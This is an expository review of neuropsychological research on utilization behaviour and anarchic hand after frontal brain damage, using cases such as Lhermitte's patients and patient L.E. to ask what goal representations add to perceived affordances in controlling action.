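# Stimulus-driven action without goal representation: what prefrontal damage and anarchic-hand syndrome suggest about the role of goals in controlling behaviour

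## Actions triggered by objects and actions guided by goals

Utilization behaviour is a disorder in which people pick up and use the objects in front of them when neither the task nor the situation calls for it. It follows some kinds of damage to the frontal lobes, the front part of the brain. In a related condition, anarchic hand, one hand makes purposeful movements against the person's will. *Exaggerated object affordance and absent automatic inhibition in alien hand syndrome* (McBride, Sumner and colleagues, 2013) describes this condition under its other common name, alien hand syndrome. In both conditions the movements are skilled and suit the object, but they don't fit the situation.

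In *Utilization Behavior*, Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone (2014) describe a case from 1992. A former teacher had damage to both sides of the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the frontal lobes. When his doctors brought him to a lecture room with a board and pens, he soon began acting as the teacher and treated the doctors as his pupils.

Teaching is normal in a lecture room, but it was inappropriate for this patient, who was among his doctors and had no lesson to give. He could perceive that the room allowed teaching, and he knew how to teach, which was apparently enough to make him start. Most people need more than that, and the usual explanation is that they also have goals. This explanation only helps if someone can say what representing a goal adds to perceiving a possible action.

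### What an object offers

In *The Theory of Affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, good or bad. Affordances depend on the animal's body. A hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, so a large object needs a handle to afford grasping. People are good at perceiving affordances. In *Behavioral and Neural Bases of Object Affordance Processing and Its Clinical Implications*, Kumar, Bach and Kourtis (2021) cite evidence that the ratio of stair height to leg length predicts whether a person sees stairs as climbable.

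Affordances do not depend on what anyone needs at the moment. Gibson was arguing against Kurt Koffka, a Gestalt psychologist who held that a postbox invites a letter only when somebody has one to post. On Gibson's view, the postbox always affords posting to anyone who writes letters in a place with a postal system, and this affordance is separate from the temporary attraction it has for someone with a letter to post. The lecture room likewise afforded teaching to everyone who walked in, including the doctors, but only one of them taught.

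Later experimenters applied the idea to mental processes. *Limb apraxia and the “affordance competition hypothesis”* (Rounis and Humphreys, 2015) describes an experiment by Tucker and Ellis in which people saw objects on a screen and pressed a button with the left or right hand to report each object's orientation. They responded faster when using the hand that was well placed to grasp the object's handle. Seeing a handle apparently prepares a grasp even when the task doesn't require picking anything up.

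Many researchers now use "affordance" for this readiness, which blurs a useful distinction, since a cup affords grasping whether or not any brain is preparing to grasp it. The finding also counts against the simplest explanation of utilization behaviour, that only the patients' brains turn sights into actions. Healthy brains do it too, so the difference has to lie in how strongly they do it or in what happens next. It is still unclear how rigid the process is. Kumar and colleagues list as unsettled whether people perceive affordances afresh, relative to their current goals, or retrieve them from memories of using the object before.

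### Schemas and habits

Teaching a class involves much more than readying a grasp. To explain how the steps of longer actions are organised, psychologists use the idea of a schema, a learned, reusable programme for a routine action such as pouring or stirring. One schema can contain others, and Botvinick and Plaut give the example of lifting a teapot, which is part of pouring tea, which is part of making tea.

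*Attention to Action* (Norman and Shallice, 1980) sets out the account that many studies of these patients have since adopted. A dormant schema is stored in memory but does not affect current behaviour. Once activated, a schema has a certain strength, and if that strength passes a threshold, the schema is selected and controls action. Activation depends on how well the scene matches the schema's trigger conditions, whether a larger schema has called it up, motivation, deliberate attention, and the influence of other active schemas. Because these influences combine, a good match with the scene could in principle be enough to push a schema past its threshold, without any contribution from what the person wants.

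A habit is a learned association between a situation and an action, strong enough for the situation to trigger the action whether or not it serves what the person wants at the time. Habit is one way to start a schema, but a person can also run the same schema on purpose, as when making tea for a guest.

Habits can have a purpose that nobody represents. In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (2021) imagines that somebody has trained her to blink by smiling whenever she blinks. Her blinks now have the purpose of producing smiles, because the smiles keep her blinking. But no thought of smiles, conscious or unconscious, causes her to blink. Learning a response to a stimulus does not by itself produce a represented goal.

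### Wanting to have drunk

A goal representation is an internal state that stands for a wanted future state and can select, correct and end actions. It works like the shopping list in an example that Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, borrows from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. The same list of groceries can serve as an inventory of what is in a bag or as a shopping list. If the list and the bag differ, the list is wrong if it is an inventory, but the shopper has more to do if it is a shopping list. A goal representation need not be conscious or take the form of words, but it must stand for the outcome, so that reaching the outcome can affect the action.

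On Millikan's account, perceiving an affordance is more primitive than reasoning from facts and desires to an action. A hen's food call means to her chicks both that there is food and that they should come, and they need no separate desire or reasoning to respond. She thinks perceived affordances likewise both represent a fact and direct action. If she is right, seeing a usable object always inclines the perceiver somewhat towards action, even without a separate desire to use it.

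A person can perceive that an action is possible without having the goal it would serve, or have the goal without perceiving a way to achieve it. A woman who has just finished two cups of tea may see another within reach and perceive that she could drink it, but not want any. On a long train journey with an empty bottle, she may want a drink but see nothing to drink.

The difference also shows over time. Suppose she is thirsty, reaches for the cup and finds it empty. She can't drink from it, but she still wants a drink, so she looks for a tap. Or suppose she has had enough when the cup is still half full. She could drink the rest just as easily, but she has reached the state she wanted, so she puts the cup back. If her behaviour depended only on what she perceived, she would give up in the first case and keep drinking in the second.

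A simpler mechanism can produce part of this, though. *Some Different Ways to Think* (Millikan, 2008) reports that for the first few days of life, a rat pup that feels a nipple against its face turns and sucks whether or not it is hungry. A few days later it does so only when hungry. On Millikan's reading, the sated pup perceives that the nipple affords sucking but does not act, while a hungry pup with no nipple nearby has the drive but no means of satisfying it. That looks a lot like the case of the woman and the cup. But the pup's hunger may do little more than enable the reflex. It determines when the pup acts and carries almost no information about the outcome.

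So stopping when full does not show that an animal or a person represents a goal in any rich sense. Going to find the tap is better evidence. In a stricter test, experimenters make a reward unwanted and see whether the animal keeps working for it.

### Selecting, correcting, and ending or withholding

Norman and Shallice hold that people can carry out well-learned sequences of actions without deliberate attention. They argue that people need deliberate attention to change a plan, do something new, or prevent a habitual act. These uses of attention correspond fairly closely to three roles a goal might have: correcting an action in progress, selecting an action, and ending or withholding one.

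Selection is the most familiar of these, because most settings offer far more actions than anyone intends to perform. Humphreys and colleagues, in work that Rounis and Humphreys review, gave patients with utilization behaviour instructions such as putting the saucer on the cup. The patients could repeat the instruction but mistakenly put the cup on the saucer. Asked to stir a pencil with a cup, they would stir the pencil in the cup. The second error is more informative because the action was novel, which makes habit a poor explanation. The physical properties of the two objects seem to have been enough to override the instruction.

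Schumacher and Hazeltine (2016) reach a compatible view from research on how people choose responses. They argue that links between particular stimuli and particular responses cannot explain these choices, and that hierarchical systems organise behaviour to meet the current task goal. In *Hierarchical cognitive control and the frontal lobes*, Badre and Desrochers (2019) give the everyday example of making coffee, a goal that stays in the background while subgoals such as grinding the beans and pouring the water come and go.

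Correction is harder to attribute to a goal. If the cup turns out heavier than expected, the grip tightens, probably without any representation of having drunk. *On Automaticity and Control* defines a feature of an action as controlled if the action has it because the agent intended it to, and as automatic otherwise. The woman intends her reach to be a reach for that cup, but she most likely has no intention about the angle of her wrist. An action can therefore be controlled in one respect and automatic in another, so asking whether the whole action is automatic is often the wrong question. Correction by a goal is clearest when the movement is going smoothly but is still a mistake, as when someone pouring tea remembers that the guest asked for coffee.

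The same patient can have trouble both withholding an action and ending it. *Supplementary Motor Complex and Disturbed Motor Control*, a study of stroke patients, describes one who grasped the examiner's hand after being asked not to, and then could not let go without using their other hand to help.

Choosing an action and withholding one may depend on different mechanisms. A person might choose well but be unable to stop, and withholding an action might need only a general brake that doesn't represent any outcome. Researchers also disagree about whether goals cause routine behaviour. Botvinick and Plaut (2004) argued that schemas and goals are epiphenomenal in such behaviour, meaning that they describe its pattern without causing it. Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, defend the traditional view that they are causes.

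### The parts of the brain involved

The parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, extracts the visual features of an object that matter for handling it. The premotor cortex, in the frontal lobe, represents possible grasps that match those features. In the model of grasping that Rounis and Humphreys describe, the prefrontal cortex then supplies information about the task, which narrows the choice of grasp.

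Researchers commonly divide the prefrontal cortex by its surfaces and roughly assign each a role. They associate the lateral part, on the outside, with keeping rules and instructions in mind, and the orbital part, above the eyes, with the value of outcomes. The medial part, on the inner surface where the two hemispheres face each other, has more to do with starting and monitoring actions. Buschman (2014) adds that the prefrontal cortex learns gradually and comes to handle behaviour directed at more abstract or distant goals.

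The supplementary motor area is also on the inner surface, behind the medial prefrontal cortex, and helps start, order and restrain actions. It is central to a model by Goldberg, summarised by Iaccarino and colleagues, that divides the control of action between two systems. A medial system, which includes this area and the neighbouring cingulate cortex, drives internally generated actions, while a lateral system handles actions prompted by the surroundings. Damage to the medial system leaves the lateral one dominant. Goldberg's model places the competition within the frontal lobe, whereas an older model placed it between the front of the brain, which restrained behaviour, and the regions behind it, which drove approach.

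The basal ganglia are clusters of cells deep in the brain, including the caudate nucleus, that form circuits with the frontal lobes and help determine which of several competing actions is carried out. The corpus callosum is the thick band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Each hemisphere mainly moves the opposite hand, so cutting the corpus callosum can leave the hands poorly coordinated. *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* links alien hand to damage in either the corpus callosum or the medial frontal lobe.

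### What damage can show

Much of the evidence comes from people with brain injuries, so drawing conclusions about normal function requires some care. The basic method is to look for a dissociation, in which a patient fails at one task but succeeds at another. The two tasks then probably depend on at least partly different processes.

Patient CD, whom Rounis and Humphreys discuss, had trouble miming the use of an object he was looking at, but only with his right hand. He could do it easily with his left, so he recognised the object and knew what it was for. He could also mime the action with his right hand when given only the object's name, so he was able to make the gesture with that hand. The fault must therefore lie somewhere between seeing the object and moving the right hand. The researchers who tested him proposed that the sight of the object evoked several right-hand actions at once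 and that he could not select among them. This may well be right, but the dissociation alone doesn't establish it, because it shows only where the fault lies.

A single dissociation may also arise simply because one task is harder, in which case almost any damage would affect it first. A double dissociation, in which a second patient shows the opposite pattern, removes most of that worry. Rounis and Humphreys mention a patient with poor knowledge of objects who made errors in acting on them. Using the real object improved this patient's actions without making the object any easier to identify. So seeing the object hindered CD's right hand, while using the real object helped the other patient, which suggests that action can draw on knowledge about an object or more directly on how it looks and feels. This isn't a classic double dissociation, since CD was miming and the other patient's actions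 improved without becoming normal.

Damage to different parts of a single system, in which possible actions compete, could produce both utilization behaviour and apraxia, a disorder of skilled, learned action. Patients with utilization behaviour use objects well but at the wrong time, while some people with apraxia seem to have the right aim but use the object incorrectly. Rounis and Humphreys suggest that possible actions compete in both disorders. In utilization behaviour the task fails to restrain a strongly afforded action, and in apraxia the competition itself may come out wrong. The difference between the disorders therefore may not mean that the brain has one system for goals and another for handling objects.

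Individual cases are also hard to interpret, because usually nobody tested the patient before the illness, and what an examiner sees afterwards is the rest of the brain adapting to the loss. The damage also varies widely. The cases of utilization behaviour that Iaccarino and colleagues collect include damage to the supplementary motor area, the cingulate cortex, the caudate nucleus, the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain) and the white matter under the frontal cortex. Damage to a relay or to connecting fibres can disturb an intact frontal region. Frontal damage also does not reliably produce the behaviour. In one study they review, only 3 of 30 patients with frontal lesions used objects that the examiners presented directly to them.

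Strokes make this harder because the damage follows arteries rather than functional boundaries. One woman in *Supplementary Motor Complex and Disturbed Motor Control* had lost the front of the corpus callosum and the whole territory of the anterior cerebral artery, which supplies the inner surface of the frontal lobe. She had both compulsive grasping and conflict between her hands, and we cannot tell from her case alone which part of the damage caused which symptom. Encephalitis, carbon monoxide poisoning and dementia can cause even more widespread damage. The former teacher had moyamoya disease, which narrows the arteries at the base of the brain. He had prefrontal damage on both sides, so we cannot tell from his case which part of that region normally stops a visitor to a lecture room from starting a lesson.

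## Lhermitte's patients, who used whatever was put before them

The French neurologist François Lhermitte named utilization behaviour. In *'Utilization behaviour' and its relation to lesions of the frontal lobes* (1983), he described patients with damage to one or both frontal lobes who grasped and used everyday objects he presented to them.

Iaccarino and colleagues reproduce Lhermitte's method. The examiner first moved objects around within the patient's view, but far enough away that taking one required a large reach. Then, while the patient's hands were free, the examiner showed a useful object, such as a glass, and brought it within reach of one hand. A healthy person would presumably ask what to do with the glass, or why the examiner was offering it. Lhermitte's patients took and used such objects, whether they saw them, felt them or both.

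Lhermitte wrote that, for these patients, presenting an object implied an order to grasp and use it. This description leaves open whether the patients were responding to the object or to the person holding it out, and later critics argued that the examiner invites the behaviour.

In the best-known example, described in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, a patient may put on a pair of glasses lying in front of him, then put a second pair on top of the first. If he had put on the first pair to see better, he would have had no reason to reach for the second. It looks as though each pair triggered the action separately.

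Accounts differ on how many patients Lhermitte had seen. The 1983 paper reports five cases as examples, including one patient whose damage to both frontal lobes was confirmed by anatomical findings. Cambier (1999), in *Loss of autonomy in humans*, counts 40 patients with damage on both sides and 5 with damage on one side at the time of Lhermitte's first description in 1981. Both could be right if Lhermitte chose his published examples from a larger group. But the five published cases can't be Cambier's five one-sided cases, because at least one of the published patients had damage on both sides.

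### Copying gestures and using objects

Lhermitte soon described a second behaviour, imitation, in which patients copy the examiner's gestures without being told to. He, Pillon and Serdaru studied both behaviours in a 1986 paper on 75 patients. Cambier reports 125 patients for that year, of whom 40 only imitated, 35 both imitated and used objects, and 50 did neither. The first two groups total 75, so the figure in the paper's title probably includes only patients who showed at least one of the behaviours. If so, the rate of utilization among the people Lhermitte examined was about 28% (35 of 125), not 35 of 75.

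According to Cambier, Lhermitte never observed utilization in healthy people or in patients whose damage spared the frontal lobes. This is good evidence that frontal damage contributes to the behaviour.

No patient in Cambier's breakdown used objects without also imitating. This fits Lhermitte and his colleagues' view that utilization is a further stage of the same decline, with patients first copying gestures and later using objects as well.

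Later evidence makes this doubtful. In *Executive and social-cognitive determinants of environmental dependency syndrome in behavioural frontotemporal dementia*, Flanagan, Lagarde and colleagues examined the records of 32 people with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, a disease that shrinks the frontal lobes and changes personality and social behaviour. Thirteen imitated and five used objects, but only three did both, so two used objects without imitating. Scores for the two behaviours were not significantly correlated. Only five patients used objects, but even two who did so without imitating are hard to reconcile with a strict sequence of stages.

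### A flat described as a museum

Lhermitte then watched patients outside the examining room. *Human autonomy and the frontal lobes. Part II* (1986) describes two patients, each with damage to one frontal lobe, in a doctor's office, a lecture room, a car, a garden, a gift shop and an apartment. Lhermitte found that they behaved as though each setting contained an order to respond to it. He called this loss of personal autonomy environmental dependency syndrome, in which a whole situation, and not only a single object, elicits a patient's behaviour. The patients' psychological traits affected the form it took.

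The best-known episode took place in Lhermitte's home. According to Iaccarino and colleagues, he described the home as a museum, and this was enough to make the patients stare at the furniture and comment on each picture.

The furniture and pictures were the same before and after he said this, so the sight of them can't fully explain what the patients did. The patients also had to know what people do in museums. Norman and Shallice's account can explain this, because hearing the word "museum" could activate a large schema for visiting one, which would then activate smaller schemas for looking and commenting. The behaviour is harder to explain by objects and grasping alone. A more ordinary possibility is that the patients believed him. Anyone who thinks they are in a museum will look at the pictures, so the failure would then be one of judging what was true.

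Other patients responded to different features of their surroundings. Iaccarino and colleagues mention a 37-year-old woman who read aloud every written word she saw, and an older woman who called out the names of objects in the room and the actions of people in it. A 65-year-old politician and amateur actor, whose brain had lost oxygen during a cardiac arrest, took on a different social role in each setting. His role-playing, like the former teacher's lesson in the lecture room, suggests that what a setting triggers depends heavily on what the person has practised.

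### The parietal-release explanation

Lhermitte proposed that the frontal lobes normally inhibit the parietal lobes, which process what a person sees and touches, and that frontal damage removes this inhibition, leaving the patient dependent on outside stimulation. He suspected that the critical damage was to the orbital surface of the frontal lobe, and perhaps to the head of the caudate nucleus.

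The idea came from the neurologist Derek Denny-Brown. In the 1950s he and Chambers worked on the older model in which the front of the brain competes with the regions behind it. In their version, the front produces a general tendency to withdraw from things, and damage there leaves the tendency to approach them unopposed. They also studied pathological grasping, and Lhermitte regarded utilization as an extension of a known disorder in which both hands grasp at things.

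The explanation has some support from studies of healthy people. The button-pressing experiment suggested that seeing a handle prepares a grasp even in an undamaged brain, and frontal damage could release that grasp.

But in Lhermitte's account the frontal lobes mainly restrain action, and the account does little to explain when they do so. A healthy person takes the glass when thirsty and leaves it alone otherwise, so the restraint has to vary with what the person wants. A general tendency to withdraw would not vary this way. The account could explain why Lhermitte's patients took the glass, but it would need something like a goal representation to explain why other people take it only some of the time.

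### Testing the explanation against the sites of damage

Lhermitte's explanation also has to account for patients whose damage lies outside the frontal cortex. *“Frontal lobe” utilization behavior associated with paramedian thalamic infarction* (1991) reports a case of this behaviour after a stroke near the middle of the thalamus. The researchers took it to mean that inhibiting responses to the surroundings depends partly on links between the thalamus and the frontal lobes. In 1995, another team described utilization behaviour after a stroke in the right thalamus.

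Several patients, including some of Lhermitte's own, had damage to the caudate nucleus, but this was rarely the only damage that could explain their behaviour. One patient with a damaged right caudate, for example, had also lost part of the left cingulate cortex.

Damage to connecting fibres can apparently be enough to cause utilization behaviour. Iaccarino and colleagues describe a 72-year-old man who had a stroke in the white matter under the upper part of the left frontal lobe. An examination of his brain tissue confirmed the lesion. He used objects both when the examiner presented them and when he was occupied with something else. His doctors suggested that utilization might be a disconnection syndrome, in which brain regions survive but the connections between them are damaged. Adachi, Kasai and Imamura, in *Environmental dependency syndrome (Lhermitte) after left frontal subcortical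 hemorrhage*, describe a similar case, an 80-year-old woman who had bled beneath the left frontal cortex and had no obvious paralysis.

All of this fits Lhermitte's explanation, but it would also fit almost any other in which frontal control fails. It weakens his suggestion about the orbital surface, since the damage in several of these patients was elsewhere.

Utilization behaviour can follow damage to the medial frontal cortex. The patient in *The origins of utilization behaviour* had damage low on the inner surfaces of both frontal lobes, and another patient developed the disorder after a stroke affecting both supplementary motor areas. Such cases have moved many researchers towards accounts like Goldberg's, in which one part of the frontal lobe normally restrains another. On this view, the parietal lobes would still supply information about objects, but the uncontrolled activity would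 be in the premotor cortex.

The location of the damage can't easily show which account is right, because both predict that frontal damage will cause the behaviour and that the behaviour depends on a working parietal lobe. Evidence about which connections the patients had lost would be more useful. As of 2014, Iaccarino and colleagues knew of no study that had used diffusion tensor imaging, which traces fibre tracts, in people with utilization behaviour.

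*The clinical and anatomical heterogeneity of environmental dependency phenomena* (2013) compared behaviour with grey matter density in 39 patients. Grasping scores correlated with density in the right superior frontal gyrus and the lower temporal lobes. Imitation scores correlated with changes in other areas, including the left medial frontal gyrus and the precuneus, which is part of the parietal lobe. This suggests that grasping and imitation have partly separate causes, rather than both resulting from a single release of parietal activity. The study provides little evidence about utilization, because only two of the patients showed it.

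Some people without any known lesion also behave this way. In 1993 Lhermitte reported imitation or utilization in 18 patients with major depression, from a group of 60 on a psychiatric ward. A later study found that boys with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder used more of the objects around them than other boys did, and started sooner. These results suggest that utilization is partly a matter of degree, and a boy who picks up an interesting object during a dull test may need no special explanation. The results are still consistent with the release account, since frontal function might be weak without visible damage.

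### Grasping, groping and disorganised action

Other disorders can look like utilization behaviour, including the grasp reflex, in which the hand closes around anything that touches the palm. Infants have this reflex, and it returns in some patients with brain damage. Examiners test for it by placing a finger or hand in the patient's palm, and some patients then can't let go. The reflex requires only contact, whereas a patient with utilization behaviour may reach across a table for a glass and drink from it.

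In groping, the patient's hand moves towards an object as though pulled by a magnet. The patient may be following something seen or felt, but the movements are repetitive and stereotyped and don't amount to using the object. For example, a patient may grope for a pen without ever writing with it.

Iaccarino and colleagues suggest that a patient who can't stop handling an object, despite the examiner's efforts, probably doesn't have utilization behaviour, though the two problems can occur together. Flanagan and colleagues, using a scale adapted from Lhermitte's, instead treat carrying on after being told to stop as the most severe grade of utilization. None of their 32 patients reached it. Four of the five who used objects stopped when told to, and the fifth stopped but started again after a short interval. Those four could evidently end the action when someone else gave them a reason to.

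Action disorganization syndrome disrupts the steps of an action. A patient making coffee may add a spoonful of butter instead of coffee powder, or put the pot on the gas without water. A patient with utilization behaviour may take the measurements, pick up the hammer and hang a picture correctly, even though nobody wanted one hung. Iaccarino and colleagues conclude that someone who can't complete routine actions most likely isn't showing utilization behaviour. This rule is useful for a first examination, but it has exceptions. Researchers have studied one man, F.K., at different times as a case of each disorder.

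The usual way to tell utilization from anarchic hand is to ask the patient, because people with utilization behaviour generally accept what they did.

### How often it occurs in dementia

Estimates of how many patients with frontotemporal dementia show utilization behaviour range from none to most. Ghosh and Dutt found it in 80% of their patients in 2010, and in none of those with Alzheimer's disease. A larger team that included both of them reported 78% in 2012, again with no cases in the Alzheimer's group. Bathgate and colleagues had reported no cases in either disease in 2001. Iaccarino and colleagues, who compare these studies, think that differences between the patients could explain part of the gap. Ghosh's patients had been ill for less time than Bathgate's (2.5 years on average against 4.2) but scored lower on a 30-point test of general mental function (17 against 21).

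More recent figures fall between these extremes, but much closer to the low end. The 2013 imaging study found utilization in only 2 of 39 patients, although 34 of the 39 grasped or imitated. Both patients who used objects were among the 18 with frontotemporal dementia, a rate of about 11% for that disease. The other 21 had progressive supranuclear palsy, a degenerative disease that resembles Parkinson's. Flanagan and colleagues used the same testing procedure and found utilization in 5 of 32 patients, or about 16%.

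Dementia severity doesn't explain this pattern well. Flanagan's patients were in the early stages and averaged about 24 on the same 30-point test, so they were less impaired than Bathgate's. Yet some of them used objects, and none of Bathgate's did.

How each study looked for the behaviour probably explains more of the difference in rates. Flanagan's clinicians placed objects such as a pencil or a mobile phone within the patient's reach, one at a time and without comment, during an interview or another task. The study that reported 78% also reviewed patients' personal histories and observed their spontaneous behaviour, which gave many more chances to find an instance.

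## Patient L.E. and whether the examiner invites the behaviour

When a doctor silently holds out a glass during an examination, many people would guess that they should do something with it. Examiners often hand patients objects for this reason, perhaps asking them to name a comb or show how a hammer works. A patient who takes the glass and drinks may be complying with what looks like a request. If so, Lhermitte's procedure mostly shows how people interpret an odd situation, and we learn little from it about what happens when goals stop controlling action.

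Evidence from healthy people gives this objection some support. Chapados Noreau (2014), in *Frontal cortical lesions and their effect on the control of memory retrieval*, compared 20 patients whose lesions affected only the frontal cortex and the white matter just beneath it with 16 patients who had temporal lobe lesions and 20 healthy people. The groups did not differ in how often they used the objects presented to them, or in how often they merely touched them. Some healthy people apparently do this too, although Lhermitte never saw it in them.

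### Objects that nobody mentioned

In *The origins of utilization behaviour* (1989), Shallice, Burgess, Schon and Baxter tried to observe the behaviour without inviting it. Their patient, L.E., had damage to both frontal lobes. When they put objects directly in front of him, as Lhermitte had done, he picked them up and used them. He also did this when they gave him other tasks and left irrelevant objects in view without drawing his attention to them.

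They called this incidental utilization and kept the term induced utilization for patients who use objects only under Lhermitte's procedure. By this definition L.E. had the incidental form, even though he also used objects that the examiners presented.

According to Iaccarino and colleagues, Shallice's team sorted L.E.'s behaviour into toying, complex toying and coherent activity. The distinction matters because many healthy people fiddle with a pen while listening to someone, which nobody would call a disorder, but it is much stranger to start an organised activity with irrelevant objects in the middle of a test.

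L.E. used objects most often in the brief intervals between tasks. He also used them more often during auditory-verbal tasks, in which he mainly had to listen and speak, than during visuomotor tasks, which occupied his eyes and hands.

### Why the intervals between tasks matter

Compliance could explain part of this pattern. Between tasks, L.E. might have assumed that the objects in front of him were the next test. But compliance is a poor explanation of what he did during the tasks, because he would have had to think that the examiners wanted two things from him at once, one of which they had never mentioned.

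Shallice and colleagues interpreted the results using Norman and Shallice's account, in which a supervisory system in the frontal lobes biases the competition among schemas towards current goals. If L.E. had lost much of this bias, his behaviour would depend on which schemas the task and his surroundings activated. A visuomotor task would activate schemas for looking and reaching, which would inhibit those that the irrelevant objects activated. The schemas for a listening task would compete less with the ones the objects activated, and between tasks hardly anything would compete with them.

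Healthy people also have no instructions during this interval, yet they usually sit and wait. Presumably they still have a goal, such as cooperating with the examination until it is over. Nothing on the desk prompts them to wait, so they have to maintain this goal themselves. L.E. may have been unable to do this. In that case, he could act appropriately as long as the examiners supplied a goal, but no goal would control his behaviour once he had no instructions.

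L.E. may have used irrelevant objects less during visuomotor tasks because his hands were busy. A person holding a pencil can't easily pick up something else, with or without frontal damage. This could account for the difference between the two kinds of task without any competition between schemas, but it doesn't explain why he used irrelevant objects at all.

It is also unclear how much of the behaviour came from damage to the frontal cortex itself. Chapados Noreau points out that L.E.'s lesion extended into the front of the corpus callosum, the right caudate nucleus and putamen (parts of the basal ganglia), and, on both sides, the internal capsule (a large bundle of fibres connecting the cortex with deeper structures). She suggests that utilization behaviour may require damage below the cortex, either alone or combined with prefrontal damage.

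Her own patients, who had no such deep damage, behaved much like healthy people, which supports her suggestion. But they differed from L.E. in other ways. Only one of the 20 had damage on both sides, and that was a small surgical excision. The patients also had almost eight years to recover, on average.

Like L.E., a patient described by Iaccarino and colleagues used objects incidentally. P.G. was a 16-year-old girl with damage to the orbital and medial frontal cortex on both sides after herpes encephalitis. The researchers who studied her also thought her behaviour was consistent with an impaired supervisory system.

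### Comparing three procedures

Single cases can't show how often frontal damage leads to induced or incidental utilization, or whether the two occur together. The neuropsychologist Jérémy Besnard and his colleagues therefore used several procedures to test the same 20 patients with frontal lesions and 20 matched healthy people. In *Contrôle exécutif et comportement d'utilisation d'objets* (2009), they found that the two forms could occur independently.

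If a patient can use objects incidentally but leave alone those a doctor holds out, the two forms of the behaviour are not simply two degrees of the same problem. This is a little surprising, because one might expect the incidental form to be the more severe, so that anyone who showed it would also use objects held out to them. Compliance can't explain such a patient either, because the behaviour would be missing when the invitation was clearest.

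In a second study, Besnard, Allain and colleagues (2010), in *Utilization behavior: Clinical and theoretical approaches*, tested 25 people with frontal lesions, 10 with damage further back in the brain and 35 controls. They added a new method, the verbal generation procedure, in which the examiner asks the patient to describe how to carry out an everyday activity. While the patient is talking, the examiner suddenly uncovers some objects. The objects are related to the activity in one condition and unrelated in the other.

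The procedure is based on the idea that describing an action partly activates it, and that seeing the right object then activates it again. For example, a pen and an envelope might appear while a patient is explaining how to write and post a letter. The procedure elicited utilization efficiently, and whether it did so seemed to depend directly on the content of the task.

The third study was the largest test of patients. Besnard, Allain and colleagues (2011), in *A contribution to the study of environmental dependency phenomena*, used all three procedures with 60 patients: 30 with frontal lesions, 20 with lesions below the cortex and 10 with lesions towards the back of the brain. Lhermitte's procedure elicited utilization in only 3 of the frontal patients, but verbal generation did so in 12 (40%). Nobody showed incidental utilization.

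The high rate under verbal generation fits Norman and Shallice's account well, because two sources of activation should push a schema past its threshold more easily than one. But it also fits the idea that patients respond to an invitation. If an examiner asks a patient to explain how to post a letter and then uncovers a pen and an envelope, the patient might well conclude that the examiner would like a demonstration. The behaviour of patients who saw unrelated objects is more informative, since neither the description nor the examiner's apparent wishes would favour using them.

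The absence of incidental cases makes it hard to treat L.E. as typical. Thirty people with frontal lesions left the objects alone when examiners did not present them or connect them with what the patient was saying. This seems consistent with the examiner normally prompting the behaviour.

Still, finding no cases in a sample of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Incidental utilization may be rare after this kind of damage. In an earlier study, De Renzi and colleagues saw utilization of any kind in only 2 of 52 frontal patients. Incidental utilization appears to be much more common in frontotemporal dementia. Iaccarino and colleagues cite a study that reported it in 66% of patients with the behavioural variant. L.E.'s case shows that it can also occur after a focal lesion.

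The procedures that researchers call incidental also differ. Nobody directed L.E.'s attention to the objects around him. In later versions, the examiner puts an object on the desk while the patient is busy. This is less of an invitation than holding the object out, but it still draws attention to it, and a patient could reasonably wonder why a clinician had just put a phone beside them.

### The social hypothesis

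In the 2011 paper, Besnard and colleagues proposed that patients misread what the examiner wants, which they called the social hypothesis. An examination is a social situation, and people usually understand such situations automatically and without effort. On this hypothesis, a patient whose doctor silently puts a glass within reach mistakes this for a request to drink.

The plain objection about compliance is that using the glass is a reasonable response that anybody might give. The social hypothesis instead treats it as a symptom of a problem with theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, want and intend. Both explanations imply that the patient's control over action could be intact. The patient would be competently pursuing the goal of doing what the doctor wants, but would be mistaken about what that is.

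The idea is also partly an old one. Lhermitte thought the behaviours were fundamentally social, and patients of his who copied gestures said they thought they had to imitate the examiner. Besnard's group found that the right orbitofrontal cortex seemed particularly involved, which is close to where Lhermitte had suspected the critical damage.

People's explanations of their own behaviour are weak evidence here, though. When a doctor asks a patient why they just saluted for no reason, the patient may give the most sensible explanation available. "I thought I had to" is a natural answer whether or not the patient had that thought before saluting.

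### Scores on executive tests

Besnard and colleagues rejected failure of control as an explanation mainly because utilization was largely unrelated to scores on executive tests. These tests are supposed to measure the abilities that a supervisory system would provide, such as planning, switching between rules and suppressing habitual responses. If utilization results from damage to that system, the patients who use objects should do badly on the tests.

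Scores on executive tests were mostly unrelated to these behaviours. In the 2009 study, utilization did not correlate with performance on any of the tests. In the 2011 study, frontal patients who depended on their surroundings differed from other frontal patients on only one executive measure, the time they took to complete the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Another team, studying frontotemporal dementia, found only weak correlations between executive measures and these behaviours. Besnard's group concluded that neuropsychologists, who often treat the "frontal" syndrome and the "dysexecutive" syndrome (a general impairment of executive abilities) as one, should separate them.

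This is a difficulty for the supervisory account, but it may be smaller than it looks because few patients in these studies used objects. With 3 users under one procedure and 12 under another, a moderate difference in test scores could easily go undetected.

The tests are also imperfect measures of frontal control, and they often disagree with one another. In another part of her thesis, Chapados Noreau gave patients with lesions limited to the frontal cortex the Frontal Assessment Battery, a short set of six subtests that clinicians use to detect frontal dysfunction. Only one subtest, in which people list as many words beginning with a given letter as they can, was sensitive to the damage.

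Two of her patients scored 17 and 15 out of 18 on the battery but did poorly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which requires people to work out a sorting rule and then abandon it when it changes without warning. If one executive test can miss a problem that another detects, utilization behaviour might reflect a problem that most executive tests miss.

L.E.'s pattern suggests what that problem could be. In an executive test, the examiner explains the task, puts the materials in front of the patient and waits for an answer. The patient has to follow a goal but does not have to come up with one or maintain it without support. L.E. used objects most in the intervals, when this support was missing. A patient could therefore do reasonably well on a structured test and still reach for the examiner's pen as soon as it ended. This would reconcile the supervisory account with the weak correlations.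 It would also make the account harder to refute, because any normal score could be attributed to the structure of the test.

### Testing whether patients misread intentions

The social hypothesis predicts that patients who use objects or imitate will do badly on tests of theory of mind. Besnard and colleagues tested this in two further studies in 2016 and found that environmental dependency was unrelated to theory of mind and, again, to executive performance.

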